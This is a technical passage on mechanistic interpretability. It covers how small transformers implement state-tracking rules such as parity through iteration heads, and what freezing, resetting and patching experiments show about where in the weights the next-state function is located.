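| 1 | 9 | 9 − 5 + 1 = 5 | End of input | End of sequence |

The last row follows from the same arithmetic. After the final state, the subtraction gives the position of the end-of-input marker, so the model can stop when it fetches that marker.

The subtraction is a substantial task for the first MLP. The model learns a separate code for each position, and the codes initially contain no information that 8 comes after 7. With strings of up to 32 inputs, the MLP must produce the right position for 528 combinations of $L$ and $t$, compared with four entries in parity's own table.

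Steps 1 to 3 are the same for copying, parity or any other rule. Only step 4 depends on $F$, and a large enough MLP can approximate any $F$ as long as the residual stream contains both arguments. The circuit also needs a residual stream wide enough to keep token codes and position codes in separate directions, so that the model can add them and still read each one without interference.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Opening the Black Box* that iteration heads attend to the model's previously generated tokens to carry interim results forward. In the circuit that Cabannes and colleagues describe, however, the heads attend to the end-of-input marker and to $x_t$, and the previous state arrives through the residual connection. This difference matters for locating $F$ because the second layer's value-output path in that circuit carries the input, not the state. If that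 path holds part of the rule, it must be the part that concerns how the model encodes $x_t$.

### The tasks and the trained models

Cabannes and colleagues trained models on copying, on parity and on a polynomial rule, $F(s,x) = sx+1$ modulo 11, where every state and input is a whole number from 0 to 10. The state starts at 0. On the inputs 3, 5, 2 the algorithm runs as follows:

$$s_1 = 0\cdot 3 + 1 = 1, \qquad s_2 = 1 \cdot 5 + 1 = 6, \qquad s_3 = 6 \cdot 2 + 1 = 13 \equiv 2.$$

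Substituting each line into the next gives $s_3 = 1 + x_3 + x_3x_2$. Longer inputs add more terms, each a product of one more input than the last. The order of the inputs matters. If the inputs are 2, 5, 3 instead, the final state is 8. But order makes no difference for parity, and a model can get the right answer by counting the 1s.

The standard model had two layers with one attention head each, a 128-dimensional residual stream, and learned token and position embeddings. The researchers drew 1,024 random input strings for each length from 1 to 32 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They drew test strings the same way, so for very short strings the test set mostly repeats the training set, since there are only 256 binary strings of length 8. At length 16, at most 1.6% of test strings would also be in the training set, and at length 32 almost none would, so memorising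 whole strings can't explain high accuracy on long inputs.

The models normalise the residual stream before each block, a detail the paper mentions only in the checklist at its end. The old state and the input could therefore in principle interact through normalisation too, as in the small example at the end of the previous section.

Models trained on either parity or copying had attention patterns that matched the ideal circuit. In a parity model processing 29 inputs, every position after the end-of-input marker attended to that marker in the first layer. In the second layer, the position that had to produce $s_t$ attended to $x_t$, forming a diagonal line in a plot of the attention weights. The models learned short strings first, and their accuracy on longer ones rose in steps.

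### When the model learns something else

Not every model learned this circuit. Cabannes and colleagues trained models with different widths and maximum lengths, and measured how often the circuit appeared by counting how many of the attention weights on the ideal targets were above 50%. The first layer almost always learned to find the end-of-input marker, except when all the strings were very short. The second layer varied more, especially in narrow models, where the position subtraction may not fit easily alongside everything else in the residual stream. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of width and maximum length, so some of the variation comes from chance.

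One alternative circuit halves the number of positions that the second head has to find. While the model reads the inputs, the first layer copies each token into the residual stream of the next position, so position 4 holds both $x_3$ and $x_4$. The second head then needs to attend only to even positions, and it attends to position 4 for both $x_3$ and $x_4$. A later part of the network must choose between the two tokens based on whether $t$ is odd or even. If the second MLP makes this choice, it computes a larger function than $F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, with two candidate inputs and a selector, so its neurons may not contain a clean table of $F$.

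Freezing the position codes during training changed the attention patterns little, but making the codes very small prevented parity models from forming an iteration head.

In a model with three layers and two heads per layer, the researchers could still recognise the pattern that finds $x_t$, but it was split across several heads in different layers. This is evidence that larger models can spread out the fetching of $x_t$. It isn't direct evidence about whether they spread out the computation of $F$, because an attention map shows where a head reads from, not what the model does with what it reads.

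On the polynomial task, across a range of widths and maximum lengths, two-layer models that wrote out their states clearly did better than both one-layer models that did the same and two-layer models that had to give the answer at once. The one-layer model from the first section that learned to write correct parity states must have used a method other than an iteration head, because, by the argument about position 8, its single head can't pick out $x_t$ in strings of every length.

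A single layer can apply a next-state function when the length of the input is fixed. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyses a one-layer transformer whose attention scores depend only on position. The model learns which positions to combine at each step, and the feed-forward block applies a fixed function $\phi$ to their average. If the two values of a bit are 1 and −1, the average of two bits is 0 when they differ and 1 or −1 when they agree, so a function that maps 0 to −1, and both 1 and −1 to 1, computes their parity. In this model, as in the one Forner and colleagues study, the designers decided before training where the rule would go.

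Cabannes and colleagues also found that for parity, in models with a width of 32 and strings of up to 32 inputs, predicting the final answer directly worked better than writing out each state. They attribute this to the position subtraction, which is harder for a narrow model than adding up 32 bits. In wide models, direct prediction tended to overfit the training strings, while training on the intermediate states led to solutions that worked on new strings.

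### Overwriting the attention patterns

An attention map might match the theoretical circuit without affecting the model's answers, so Cabannes and colleagues intervened on the maps, a form of activation patching. When they replaced the learned attention patterns with ideal ones, in which each head attends only where the circuit requires, accuracy stayed high. When they removed either the first head's focus on the end-of-input marker or the second head's focus on $x_t$, accuracy fell to near chance.

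These results are good evidence that the trained models use the iteration head. The ideal patterns are enough to maintain the behaviour with all other weights unchanged, and the behaviour needs both points of focus. The results also make it unlikely that the models recounted the inputs at each step. With the ideal patterns, the latest position receives information only from the end-of-input marker and position $t$, so a model could recount only if it had gathered a running total at position $t$ while reading the inputs.

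However, the intervention leaves $F$ unchanged. It overwrites the product of the query-key matrices and keeps the value-output paths, both MLPs and the unembedding. A copying model and a parity model with the same attention patterns could therefore give the same results in this test.

### From the polynomial rule to parity

If the iteration head is independent of the rule, it should be reusable. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by training models on the polynomial task for 200 epochs, then switching the data to parity and continuing to train the whole network. At the switch, they reset the optimiser's record of past gradients. They used strings of up to 16 inputs, with 512 strings per length, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

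The iteration head had already formed when training switched from the polynomial task to parity, and the models learned to reuse it in fewer than 30 epochs. Including the polynomial phase, they learned parity in under 300 epochs, while models trained on parity from the start took about 1,000. The NeurIPS 2024 slides *Iteration Heads* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) suggest that a similar effect might help explain why adding code to the training data of language models is useful.

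The polynomial rule is easier to learn than parity, even though it has 121 entries and parity has four. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that this is because parity has too many solutions. A model can count, apply the rule step by step or mix the two, and these solutions may require conflicting changes to the weights. The polynomial rule depends on the order of the inputs, which excludes many of the alternatives. As evidence, they note that the strength of the iteration head varied a lot between runs on parity.

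The number of symbols may matter too. A head that reads the wrong position still gets the right input about half the time in parity, but only about one time in 11 in the polynomial task, which has 11 possible inputs. In the polynomial task, a wrong input always gives a wrong new state unless the old state is 0. Training on that task therefore penalises imprecise attention more heavily. The experiment changes the order-dependence and the number of symbols together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

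The speed of the transfer is some evidence about where $F$ is located, but it doesn't identify specific weights. The models kept most of the fetching circuit and quickly learned a new rule, but every weight was free to change, so any combination of the second MLP, the value-output path and the unembedding could have provided that rule.

### Retraining only the second MLP

A more selective experiment does give evidence about where the model implements the next-state function. Cabannes and colleagues trained a two-layer model on copying, then fine-tuned only the second MLP on parity data. They froze the embeddings, both attention layers, the first MLP and the unembedding. The model reached 100% accuracy on parity.

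The change that the MLP had to make was small in one sense. In the ideal circuit, the last step is a table whose two arguments are the latest token and the fetched token:

| Latest token | Fetched token | Copying | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | End of input | End of sequence | End of sequence |

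The two rules differ only when the latest state is 1 and another input remains, in which case parity gives the opposite of the copied bit. As the previous section explained, this change still has to be nonlinear, so the second MLP is a natural place for it.

For this to work with the other weights frozen, the attention patterns learned from copying had to be usable for parity, the value-output path had to deliver $x_t$ in a form the MLP could use, and the unembedding had to map the MLP's new output to the correct token. The residual stream also had to retain the latest state, even though copying doesn't need it. This condition is easy to meet because the state is the current token, which the residual connection passes along by default.

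Cabannes and colleagues take the result as evidence that the second MLP implements $F$. It is certainly evidence that the second MLP can implement parity when the rest of the network comes from a copying model, but it is weaker evidence that this MLP implemented the original copying rule. Copying doesn't require an MLP, so the model may have copied through the value-output path and the unembedding, with the second MLP contributing little. Fine-tuning would then have added a correction for the cases where the latest state is 1. The frozen matrices would still implement copying, with the MLP overriding them in those two rows of the table.

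### The evidence for joint implementation

After this experiment, the paper reports in one sentence that, in more general settings, the second MLP, the value and output matrices of the second attention layer, and the unembedding matrix jointly implement $F$. It gives no figure or number to support this and does not specify how much each matrix contributed.

The appendix doesn't fill the gap. It covers how often parity models learn an iteration head, the effect of different optimisers, the three-layer model's attention maps and the experiments with position codes. The conference slides present the two-layer circuit and the transfer from the polynomial task to parity, but not joint implementation. The code is public in Facebook Research's *PAL* repository, but the front page only identifies the paper's folder and gives no results.

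So the published evidence for joint implementation is only a statement by researchers who had trained and examined many such models. Their statement deserves some weight, and the algebra of the transformer makes it plausible. But the paper gives much more evidence for the iteration head, including attention maps, comparisons across widths and lengths, and the results of overwriting the attention patterns.

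The word "jointly" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model trained from scratch spreads the computation over several matrices, or that a model has to change several matrices to learn a new rule. One of these claims can be true without the other.

The polynomial rule provides an example of the first. Every number from 1 to 10 is a power of 2 modulo 11, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. For instance, 6 is $2^9$ and 2 is $2^1$. Their product is $2^{10}$, which equals 1 modulo 11, and adding 1 gives 2, the last state in the example above. A transformer could divide up the work accordingly:

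- The value-output path writes the exponent of $x_t$ into the residual stream, with a separate code for 0, which is not a power of 2.
- The second MLP reads the exponent of $s_{t-1}$ from the token's embedding, adds the two exponents and produces a code for the product.
- The unembedding gives the highest score to the number one above that product.

In this network, the value-output path prepares one argument, the MLP multiplies, and the unembedding adds 1, so no single matrix computes $sx+1$. This division is only an illustration, and Cabannes and colleagues do not report finding it in their models.

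Such a network could also pass the test run on the copying model. The exponent of $x_t$ still identifies $x_t$, and the unembedding still has a distinct direction for each number. If someone froze both and retrained the second MLP on another rule, a large enough MLP could learn to decode the exponents, apply the new rule and write its answer in the code the unembedding uses. Fine-tuning one MLP could then reach 100% accuracy even though three parts of the network had together computed the original rule.

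## Training or resetting one group of weights at a time

Cabannes and colleagues showed that the second MLP of a copying model could learn parity while everything else stayed frozen. They did not report results for training only the same model's unembedding, or only the value and output matrices of its second layer, so it is hard to say whether the MLP was special. Other researchers have trained or reset groups of transformer weights one at a time, though mostly on other tasks, and their results help us judge what such experiments can reveal about where a rule was before training began.

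### What success with one group shows

When a model learns a task while only one group of its weights is trained, the frozen weights may already contain most of the ability it needs. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and the model's accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. An arbitrary next-state function with 11 states and 11 inputs takes about 419 bits to write down (121 entries at 3.46 bits each). The update is too small to hold even one such table, so most of the ability to solve word problems must already have been in the frozen weights. The training method also mattered, since training 13 numbers on worked examples instead of with reinforcement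 learning raised accuracy only to 83%.

A successful edit may also fail to single out a location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthful answers in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used simple classifiers (probes) to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this with random sets of 16 heads, and the heads chosen by the probes did much better. This comparison may have favoured the chosen heads, because the fixed vectors came from the same activation statistics used to choose them. When they instead trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and as well as an edit to every layer. They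 then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone, none of which had scored highly on the probes.

Truthfulness is a loose trait that many different changes might promote, and a transition table is much more specific. Random heads would probably not do so well at turning copying into parity. Still, the experiment shows that a random baseline is fair only if each location gets its own best edit, and it fits the weak link between causal tracing and successful editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

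Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, argue that reasoning depends mainly on the attention output matrix, $W_O$. Part of their evidence comes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions while freezing different weights. Training only the embeddings, unembedding and normalisation parameters lowered accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 83.6% to 75.6%. Also training the output matrices raised it to 89.0%, close to the 90.6% from training everything. The drop rules out the embeddings and unembedding as the source of the gain. However, every model that improved had $W_O$ among its trained weights. Shao and Wu did not train the MLPs or the query, key and value matrices without $W_O$, so the results do not show that training $W_O$ works better than training those weights instead.

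Even if only one group can learn a task, the computation may happen in other weights. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with low-rank adapters, which add a product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. They put adapters only on the query, key and value matrices. They intervened on each block's output and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred token changed. The MLPs, whose weights had not changed, accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention for 41.6%. The adapters changed what attention wrote to the residual stream, and the unchanged MLPs processed it. The value-output edit that reversed parity in the small network works the same way.

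The copying-to-parity result would be stronger evidence if every other group had failed when trained alone from the same copying model. Cabannes and colleagues could have tested this separately for the unembedding, the embeddings, the first MLP, and the second layer's value and output matrices. Because the groups differ in size, one should also compare equal numbers of trainable weights, and choose the learning rate for each group separately. Training a random selection of weights from across the network would show whether any selection of that size is enough. Comparing the original run with one that trains the second MLP in a network whose other weights are random would measure what the copying model's frozen weights contributed.

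### Random layers between trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested what a transformer can do when its inner layers are not trained. They set all the attention and MLP weights to random values, froze them, and trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding.

One of their tasks was addition modulo 199, in which the model reads two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must give the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 199. This is the next-state function of a running total, $F(s,x) = s+x$, but the model applies it only once per problem. With a modulus of 2, it would be parity. Zhong and Andreas trained transformers with two layers and a width of 1,024 on 95% of the 39,601 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. When they trained only the embeddings and the unembedding, which made up less than 2% of the weights, the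 median test accuracy over ten random initializations was 100%.

Training fewer matrices gave these medians:

| Trained weights | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Token and position embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would be correct about 0.5% of the time. With only the unembedding trained, the model can only take weighted sums of the features that the random layers compute from random input codes. There are enough of these features to fit nearly half of the training pairs, but they do not capture addition.

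The trained embeddings have a structure that helps to explain the success. The numbers lie around circles, so that one can think of $a$ as an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/199$ for some whole number $k$. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, which wrap around at the right point automatically. To find the sum, the network needs products of the two inputs' coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

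The unembedding can then give the highest score to the number $c$ whose angle is closest to $\theta_a+\theta_b$. The embeddings provide the sines and cosines, but the random layers have to multiply them, because each token's embedding is fixed before the model combines it with anything else. These layers are nonlinear, and with 1,024 dimensions they transform their inputs in many ways, some of which are close enough to the required products for the unembedding to use.

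Zhong and Andreas call this "subspace selection". On their account, the random network already computes addition correctly on a small set of directions (a subspace), so training doesn't build a circuit for it. Training instead finds input codes that confine the activations to that subspace and output codes that read the answer from it. As evidence, they measured how much of the variation in the activations lies along the ten most important directions. In the random models for modular addition, it was 73% at the embeddings, 64% after the first layer and 45% after the second, compared with 42%, 22% and 14% in fully trained models. The ten most variable coordinates accounted for only about 3%, so the models were not using a small subset of neurons.

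The account fits some tasks better than others. When the task was to look up a value earlier in the prompt, the random models' activations were less concentrated than those of fully trained models. But the account does correctly predict that random layers need to be wide. At a width of 16, the random model's accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained model of that width reached 97.2%. Zhong and Andreas also trained random transformers to imitate other transformers, and the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 32.

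Random transformers also cannot memorise large arbitrary tables. In a test with 262,144 random associations, a random transformer of width 128 memorised 4.5% of them, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. Trained embeddings can therefore select a simple, structured rule like addition from a random network, but they could not select an arbitrary next-state function with a large table.

In such a model, everything specific to addition is in the embeddings and the unembedding, because the inner weights are random and would have been the same for any other task. But these outer matrices cannot combine two inputs, so the inner layers do that. The weights that training has to change are therefore different from the weights that carry out the nonlinear step, and a search for one group would miss the other. The two groups clearly implement addition jointly, and neither outer matrix was enough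 on its own.

It also raises the chance that a trained copying model has enough unused nonlinearity to compute parity. If so, training only that model's embeddings and unembedding together might work as well as training its second MLP did.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) provides some evidence that embeddings hold a reusable part of arithmetic rules in ordinary trained models. Frozen embeddings from a model that had learned addition helped new models learn $2a \pm b$ and $2a \pm 3b$ sooner. For the closely related rule $ab \pm b$, the frozen body of a transformer that had learned multiplication helped instead.

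Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, reversed the design by freezing one group at its random starting values and training the rest. Their transformers learned addition modulo 599 perfectly with random query-key matrices, and even with a random attention pattern that ignored the input. In the k-hop task, the model must repeatedly find the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one, which amounts to applying a next-state function whose table is in the prompt. Accuracy was 99.99% with everything trained, 99.89% with random MLPs and 96.73% with random query-key matrices, but only 48.58% with the fixed attention pattern. The rest of the network can therefore adapt to either random MLPs or random query-key matrices, as long as attention can still respond to the input. A fully trained model may still rely heavily on its MLPs,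 even if it could have learned the task without training them.

Dong and colleagues also found that models with random layers did worse at ten-digit addition when they were deeper. When only the embeddings and unembedding were trained, accuracy was 100% with two layers but 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with sixteen. They attribute the drop to rank collapse, in which the vectors for different tokens become more alike as they pass through random layers. So Zhong and Andreas's result is best taken as a warning about small, shallow models, the kind that Cabannes and colleagues also studied.

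### Learning a new graph search with one module

Peng and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of modules. Their model has eight layers, a width of 512 and 25 million parameters. They first trained all its weights on two tasks at once. One task was breadth-first search, in which the model receives a description of a 32-node graph, a starting node and a target, and writes out the edges in the order the search follows them. The other was to memorise 196,000 sequences of 64 random tokens, enough to fill the model's estimated capacity. The trained model got the whole breadth-first trace right on 93.25% of new graphs.

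Peng and colleagues then taught this model depth-first search, with only one type of module trainable across all eight layers. The MLPs contain almost four times as many weights as the query-key matrices or the value and output matrices, so the researchers added two versions of MLP training with about 4.2 million trainable weights. One used a low-rank adapter, and the other trained a random subset of the MLPs' channels. The results below are averages over three runs:

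| Trained weights | Number trained | Depth-first accuracy | Share of memorised data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 4.2 million | about 91.2% | 54% |
| Value-output | 4.2 million | about 91.2% | 19% |
| All MLP weights | 15.7 million | 90.5% | 28% |
| MLP adapter | 4.2 million | 86.1–86.5% | 26% |
| Part of the MLP | 4.2 million | 86.1–86.5% | 39% |

All three kinds of module learned the new search about equally well when size was ignored, so a researcher who had tried only one of them could have concluded that the skill belonged there. In the size-matched runs, attention did better by about five percentage points. That is a real difference in how efficiently the modules learn, but every option still got more than 86% of the traces exactly right, so the experiment did not identify one place where the procedure must go.

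The last column gives another reason not to assume that data lost when a group of weights is trained was stored in those weights. Training the value-output path made the model lose about four-fifths of the memorised data. But when Peng and colleagues mixed just 1% of the old sequences into the depth-first training, the model kept 76% of the data after value-output training and 56% after MLP training. Such a small sample could not have retaught the rest, so much of the original loss must have been a loss of access to data stored elsewhere.

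Graph search is also an awkward test for locating a next-state function. Suppose node 0 is connected to nodes 1 and 2, and node 1 is also connected to node 3. A breadth-first search from node 0 to node 3 follows the edges 0–1, 0–2 and 1–3. A depth-first search that takes neighbours in the same order follows 0–1 and then 1–3. The two procedures have the same history after writing 0–1, but breadth-first search next visits another neighbour of node 0, while depth-first search visits a neighbour of node 1. In either case, the model must find the right part of the graph description in its prompt and choose a node it has not visited.

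Switching from one search to the other therefore largely means changing where the model attends next, which the query-key matrices determine. The state is also harder to isolate. It includes the nodes already visited and those still waiting, which the model never outputs as a single token and has to reconstruct from the edges so far. Every step mixes retrieval with state update, so good results from training attention could come from better retrieval, a new update rule or both.

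Copying and parity separate the two much more cleanly, because the model needs the same $x_t$ for both. Retraining only the query-key matrices would be a strange way to move from one to the other. Whenever the old state was 1, the head would have to attend to something other than $x_t$ that indicated the opposite bit, and no position reliably holds it. Peng and colleagues' preference for attention and Cabannes and colleagues' success with an MLP do not conflict, because the experiments changed different kinds of rule.

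### From recovery speed to location

Peng and colleagues compared modules using reset-and-recovery, reasoning that an ability should return quickly if the reset module played only a supporting role. Removing modules could not show which mattered most, because removing any one of them destroyed both abilities. They also could not calculate how much memorised data each module held, because their measure applies only to the whole model.

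Peng and colleagues reset one type of module at a time and retrained the model on breadth-first search. Accuracy eventually returned to nearly 100% in every case, so they compared the early part of the recovery. Among complete modules, accuracy recovered fastest after the MLPs were reset, followed by the value-output path, the query-key matrices, and all the attention weights together. Module size doesn't explain this order, because the MLPs have the most weights. A size-matched reset of some MLP channels did even less harm. The researchers conclude that attention primarily implements the search procedure and that the MLPs support it.

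Attention may also recover slowly because it is slow to learn, whatever it contains. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied a one-layer transformer that reads a sequence of numbers and gives the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. In ordinary training, the model made little progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. To find out what caused the delay, they took some weights from a trained model, froze them, and trained the remaining weights from scratch.

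A new MLP and unembedding learned the task quickly, without the long plateau, when the trained attention and embeddings were kept. Keeping only the trained query and key matrices and the embeddings was enough to get this result. Starting with a trained MLP didn't shorten the plateau, and neither did starting with trained embeddings and a trained unembedding. The slow part of training was learning to find the right two numbers. The nonlinear step needed to add them modulo 17 has to come after attention, because the positions to attend to are the same for every input sequence.

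The same is likely to be true of the iteration head. Parity models learned far faster when an earlier task had already given them the right attention patterns. A trained parity model would probably recover slowly from a reset of its query-key matrices and quickly from a reset of its second MLP. By Peng and colleagues' reasoning, this would suggest that attention primarily implements parity. That might be a fair description of the whole procedure, including the search for $x_t$, but it would be wrong for the next-state function, since a copying model has the same attention patterns.

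Peng and colleagues consider whether MLPs just learn faster, and respond that MLPs learned depth-first search less efficiently than attention did. But that experiment measured how well a module could learn a new skill while everything else stayed frozen. After a reset, the module has to relearn its old role, and the other modules, which are already trained and can also adjust, help it do so. Gopalani and Hu's test is closer to this situation, and in it a new MLP learned quickly beside trained attention. A better control for graph search would measure how long each module takes to learn its role when the others are already trained, on several tasks with different update rules but the same retrieval. If the recovery time stayed the same across the rules, it would reflect the retrieval.

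A reset can also affect learning without erasing a skill. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained language models without a particular skill for so long that they could no longer learn it. Fresh query-key weights restored the ability to learn it in six out of six runs, while fresh value weights did so in none. The models had never had the skill, so the reset removed an obstacle to learning it. Recovery speed after a reset can therefore reflect both what the model lost and a change in how easily it learns.

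Peng and colleagues ran a much better test for memorised data. They trained a model only on random sequences, reset one module, retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences, and tested it on the other nine-tenths. The model can't work out one random sequence from another, so anything it recalled must have survived the reset. With a small amount of data, it recovered 42% of the held-out information after a query-key reset and 35% after a value-output reset, but 0.00% after an MLP reset. The speed of learning can't explain this difference. The MLPs held the data, and attention mostly provided access to it.

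In this test, recovery after a query-key reset fell to about 3% and then to about 2% as the amount of data grew, probably because a small sample no longer restored access. Low recovery is harder to interpret than high recovery because it can mean either that the data were in the reset module or that the model could no longer reach them.

One could apply this design to next-state functions by replacing parity with an arbitrary table of 2,500 entries, for example one with 50 states and 50 inputs. After a model had learned the table, one would reset a module, retrain on a tenth of the entries, and test the rest. Since the entries follow no pattern, the model could not infer the untrained ones from those it was retrained on. If it recovered them after a reset of the value-output path but not after a reset of the second MLP, that would be good evidence that the MLP stored them. If it recovered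 some of them after either reset, the table might be spread across both. The result would apply only to arbitrary tables, since a model might store a compact rule such as parity elsewhere.

### A pretrained model, and the matrices left out

Peng and colleagues repeated the module-by-module training on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. In their code-execution task, the model reads a short program and an input and predicts the output. They trained it on 22,666 programs and tested it on 800 others. Training only the query-key matrices gave 29.4% accuracy, training only the value-output path gave 29.2%, and training only the MLPs gave 21.1%. The choice of test problems can't explain the eight-point gap between the MLPs and the other two groups, but the gap between query-key and value-output is too small to tell them apart.

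Training attention also worked better than training the MLPs on the two other tasks that required the model to process its prompt. When the model converted a conversation into a software command, training the query-key matrices gave 55.6% and training the MLPs gave 41.3%. When it had to answer from a passage that contradicted what it knew, the figures were 91.7% and 80.7%. The MLPs did much better at learning new facts, reaching 92.2%, compared with 30.0% for the value-output path and 1.0% for the query-key matrices. These results match the pattern from the synthetic model, but every module was trained with the same learning rate, so some of the gaps might narrow if each had its own.

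Running a program is a kind of state tracking, because its variables change from line to line. But the training examples contained only the final output, so the model had to work out those changes internally and could not apply one next-state function to a state it had just written. The scores also cover the whole task, from finding the relevant line to writing the result in the right form, so an advantage for attention could arise at any stage.

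Peng and colleagues never tested the embeddings or the unembedding on their own. In the synthetic model, they trained and reset the attention matrices and the MLPs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they kept the embeddings and the unembedding frozen in every run, including the one described as full training. That model uses the same matrix for both, so changing the output codes would also have changed the input codes. The unembedding is one of the matrices that Cabannes and colleagues named in their general case. Zhong and Andreas found that models could not learn modular addition without training the unembedding, at least when the inner layers were random.

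The groups are also too broad to test the claim about the iteration head directly. Peng and colleagues trained or reset one type of module in every layer at once. In a two-layer parity model, that would combine the first MLP, which only helps to locate the next input, with the second MLP, and the first layer's value-output path with the second layer's. To compare the second MLP, the second value-output path and the unembedding as possible locations of the next-state function, one would have to train and reset each separately, in a model that writes out its states one at a time.

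## Patching and ablation in models that write out each state

Patching and ablation leave a model's weights unchanged, whereas retraining a group of weights changes the model that a researcher is trying to understand. Zhang and colleagues applied patching to transformers that had learned to write out each state in turn, using next-state functions much larger than parity's.

### Three groups with sixty elements

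In their tasks, every input and every state is an element of a group, and the next state is the product of the old state and the input. They chose three groups, each with 60 elements, so each transition table has 3,600 entries:

- $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ is addition modulo 60, like the minutes on a clock. From state 50, the input 25 leads to state 15. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the final state.
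- $A_5$ contains the reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Order matters here, and the group is not "soluble", which makes it one of the harder problems described in the first section.
- $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ combines an even reordering of four objects (there are 12) with a number modulo 5. Order matters, but the group is soluble.

The model is similar to GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. It reads the inputs $m_1, \dots, m_n$, then a separator, then the states so far, $q_1, \dots, q_{i-1}$, and has to write $q_i$. In this notation, $m_i$ is the current input $x_t$ and $q_{i-1}$ is the old state $s_{t-1}$.

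Writing out the states gave nearly perfect accuracy on all three groups, even on sequences 100 times as long as the number of layers in the model. Transformers that reused their layers or generated meaningless "pause" tokens failed on longer sequences. In a harder test, each training sequence drew its inputs from one part of the group (for $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, either the numbers below 30 or the rest), and the test sequences mixed the parts. The model still generalised perfectly, so it probably didn't rely on patterns in the inputs alone.

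### Where patching had an effect

To find the components that produce $q_i$, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on a prompt with the answer $q$ and on a second prompt with a different answer, $q'$. They then patched the output of one MLP or attention head from the second run into the first. If $P$ is the model's probability for an answer before the replacement and $P^*$ is its probability afterwards, the effect is

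$$\text{IE} = \frac12\left[\frac{P^*(q')-P(q')}{P(q')} + \frac{P(q)-P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right].$$

The score is high when the patch makes the second prompt's answer more likely and the original answer less likely. Because it uses relative changes, it can be high even when the model's answer stays the same. Suppose a patch lowers $P(q)$ from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises $P(q')$ from 0.001 to 0.01. The score is $\frac12(9 + 0.5) = 4.75$, and nearly all of it comes from the increase in $P(q')$, which is still only 0.01.

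On $A_5$, the largest effects at every step came from the first MLP at the position of $m_i$ and the last few MLPs at the final position, where the model holds $q_{i-1}$ and has to produce $q_i$. Individual attention heads had little effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly implement the state transition.

But attention is also essential, because the first MLP at the position of $m_i$ can influence a prediction at a later position only if attention heads carry its output there. The MLP's large effect therefore shows that the heads matter together, even though each one matters little alone. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in an appendix. A linear probe could read $m_i$ from the middle and later layers at the final position with an accuracy above 0.9, but when they stopped that position from attending to $m_i$, the accuracy fell to nearly zero.

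Some attention heads read the input $m_i$ directly from its position. On longer sequences, the model also gathered the inputs at the separator, and other heads read from there. When several heads supply the same input, patching one leaves the others to supply the right value. A low score for each head is therefore weak evidence that the value-output paths play no part in the next-state function.

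### Sorting neurons by state

Zhang and colleagues next measured how much each late MLP raised the logit of the correct state. They multiplied each MLP's output by the unembedding matrix, a method called the logit lens. The last MLP accounted for 72% of the increase.

This figure measures only the part of an MLP's output that the unembedding can read directly. If an earlier MLP combined the input and the old state but wrote the result in a different encoding, and the last MLP only translated it, the figure would still attribute most of the result to the last MLP. The figure also measures the combined effect of the MLP's output weights and the unembedding, so it can't separate their contributions.

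They then looked at individual neurons. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is neuron $j$'s activation and $v_j$ is its row of output weights. For each neuron, the researchers followed these steps:

1. Record its activation for all 3,600 pairs of an input and an old state.
2. Multiply each activation by the logit that $v_j$ gives to the correct next state for that pair.
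3. Take the 60 pairs with the largest products.
4. Compare them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state, and assign the neuron to a state if the match is good enough.

They measured the match with the F1 score, which here is the share of the 60 pairs that the two sets have in common. The threshold was 0.2, or 12 of the 60 pairs. A random set would share one pair with a given state's set on average, for a score of 0.017. By this standard, 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP matched a state, compared with 79.6% in the MLP before it and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of the last MLP's neurons matched a state perfectly.

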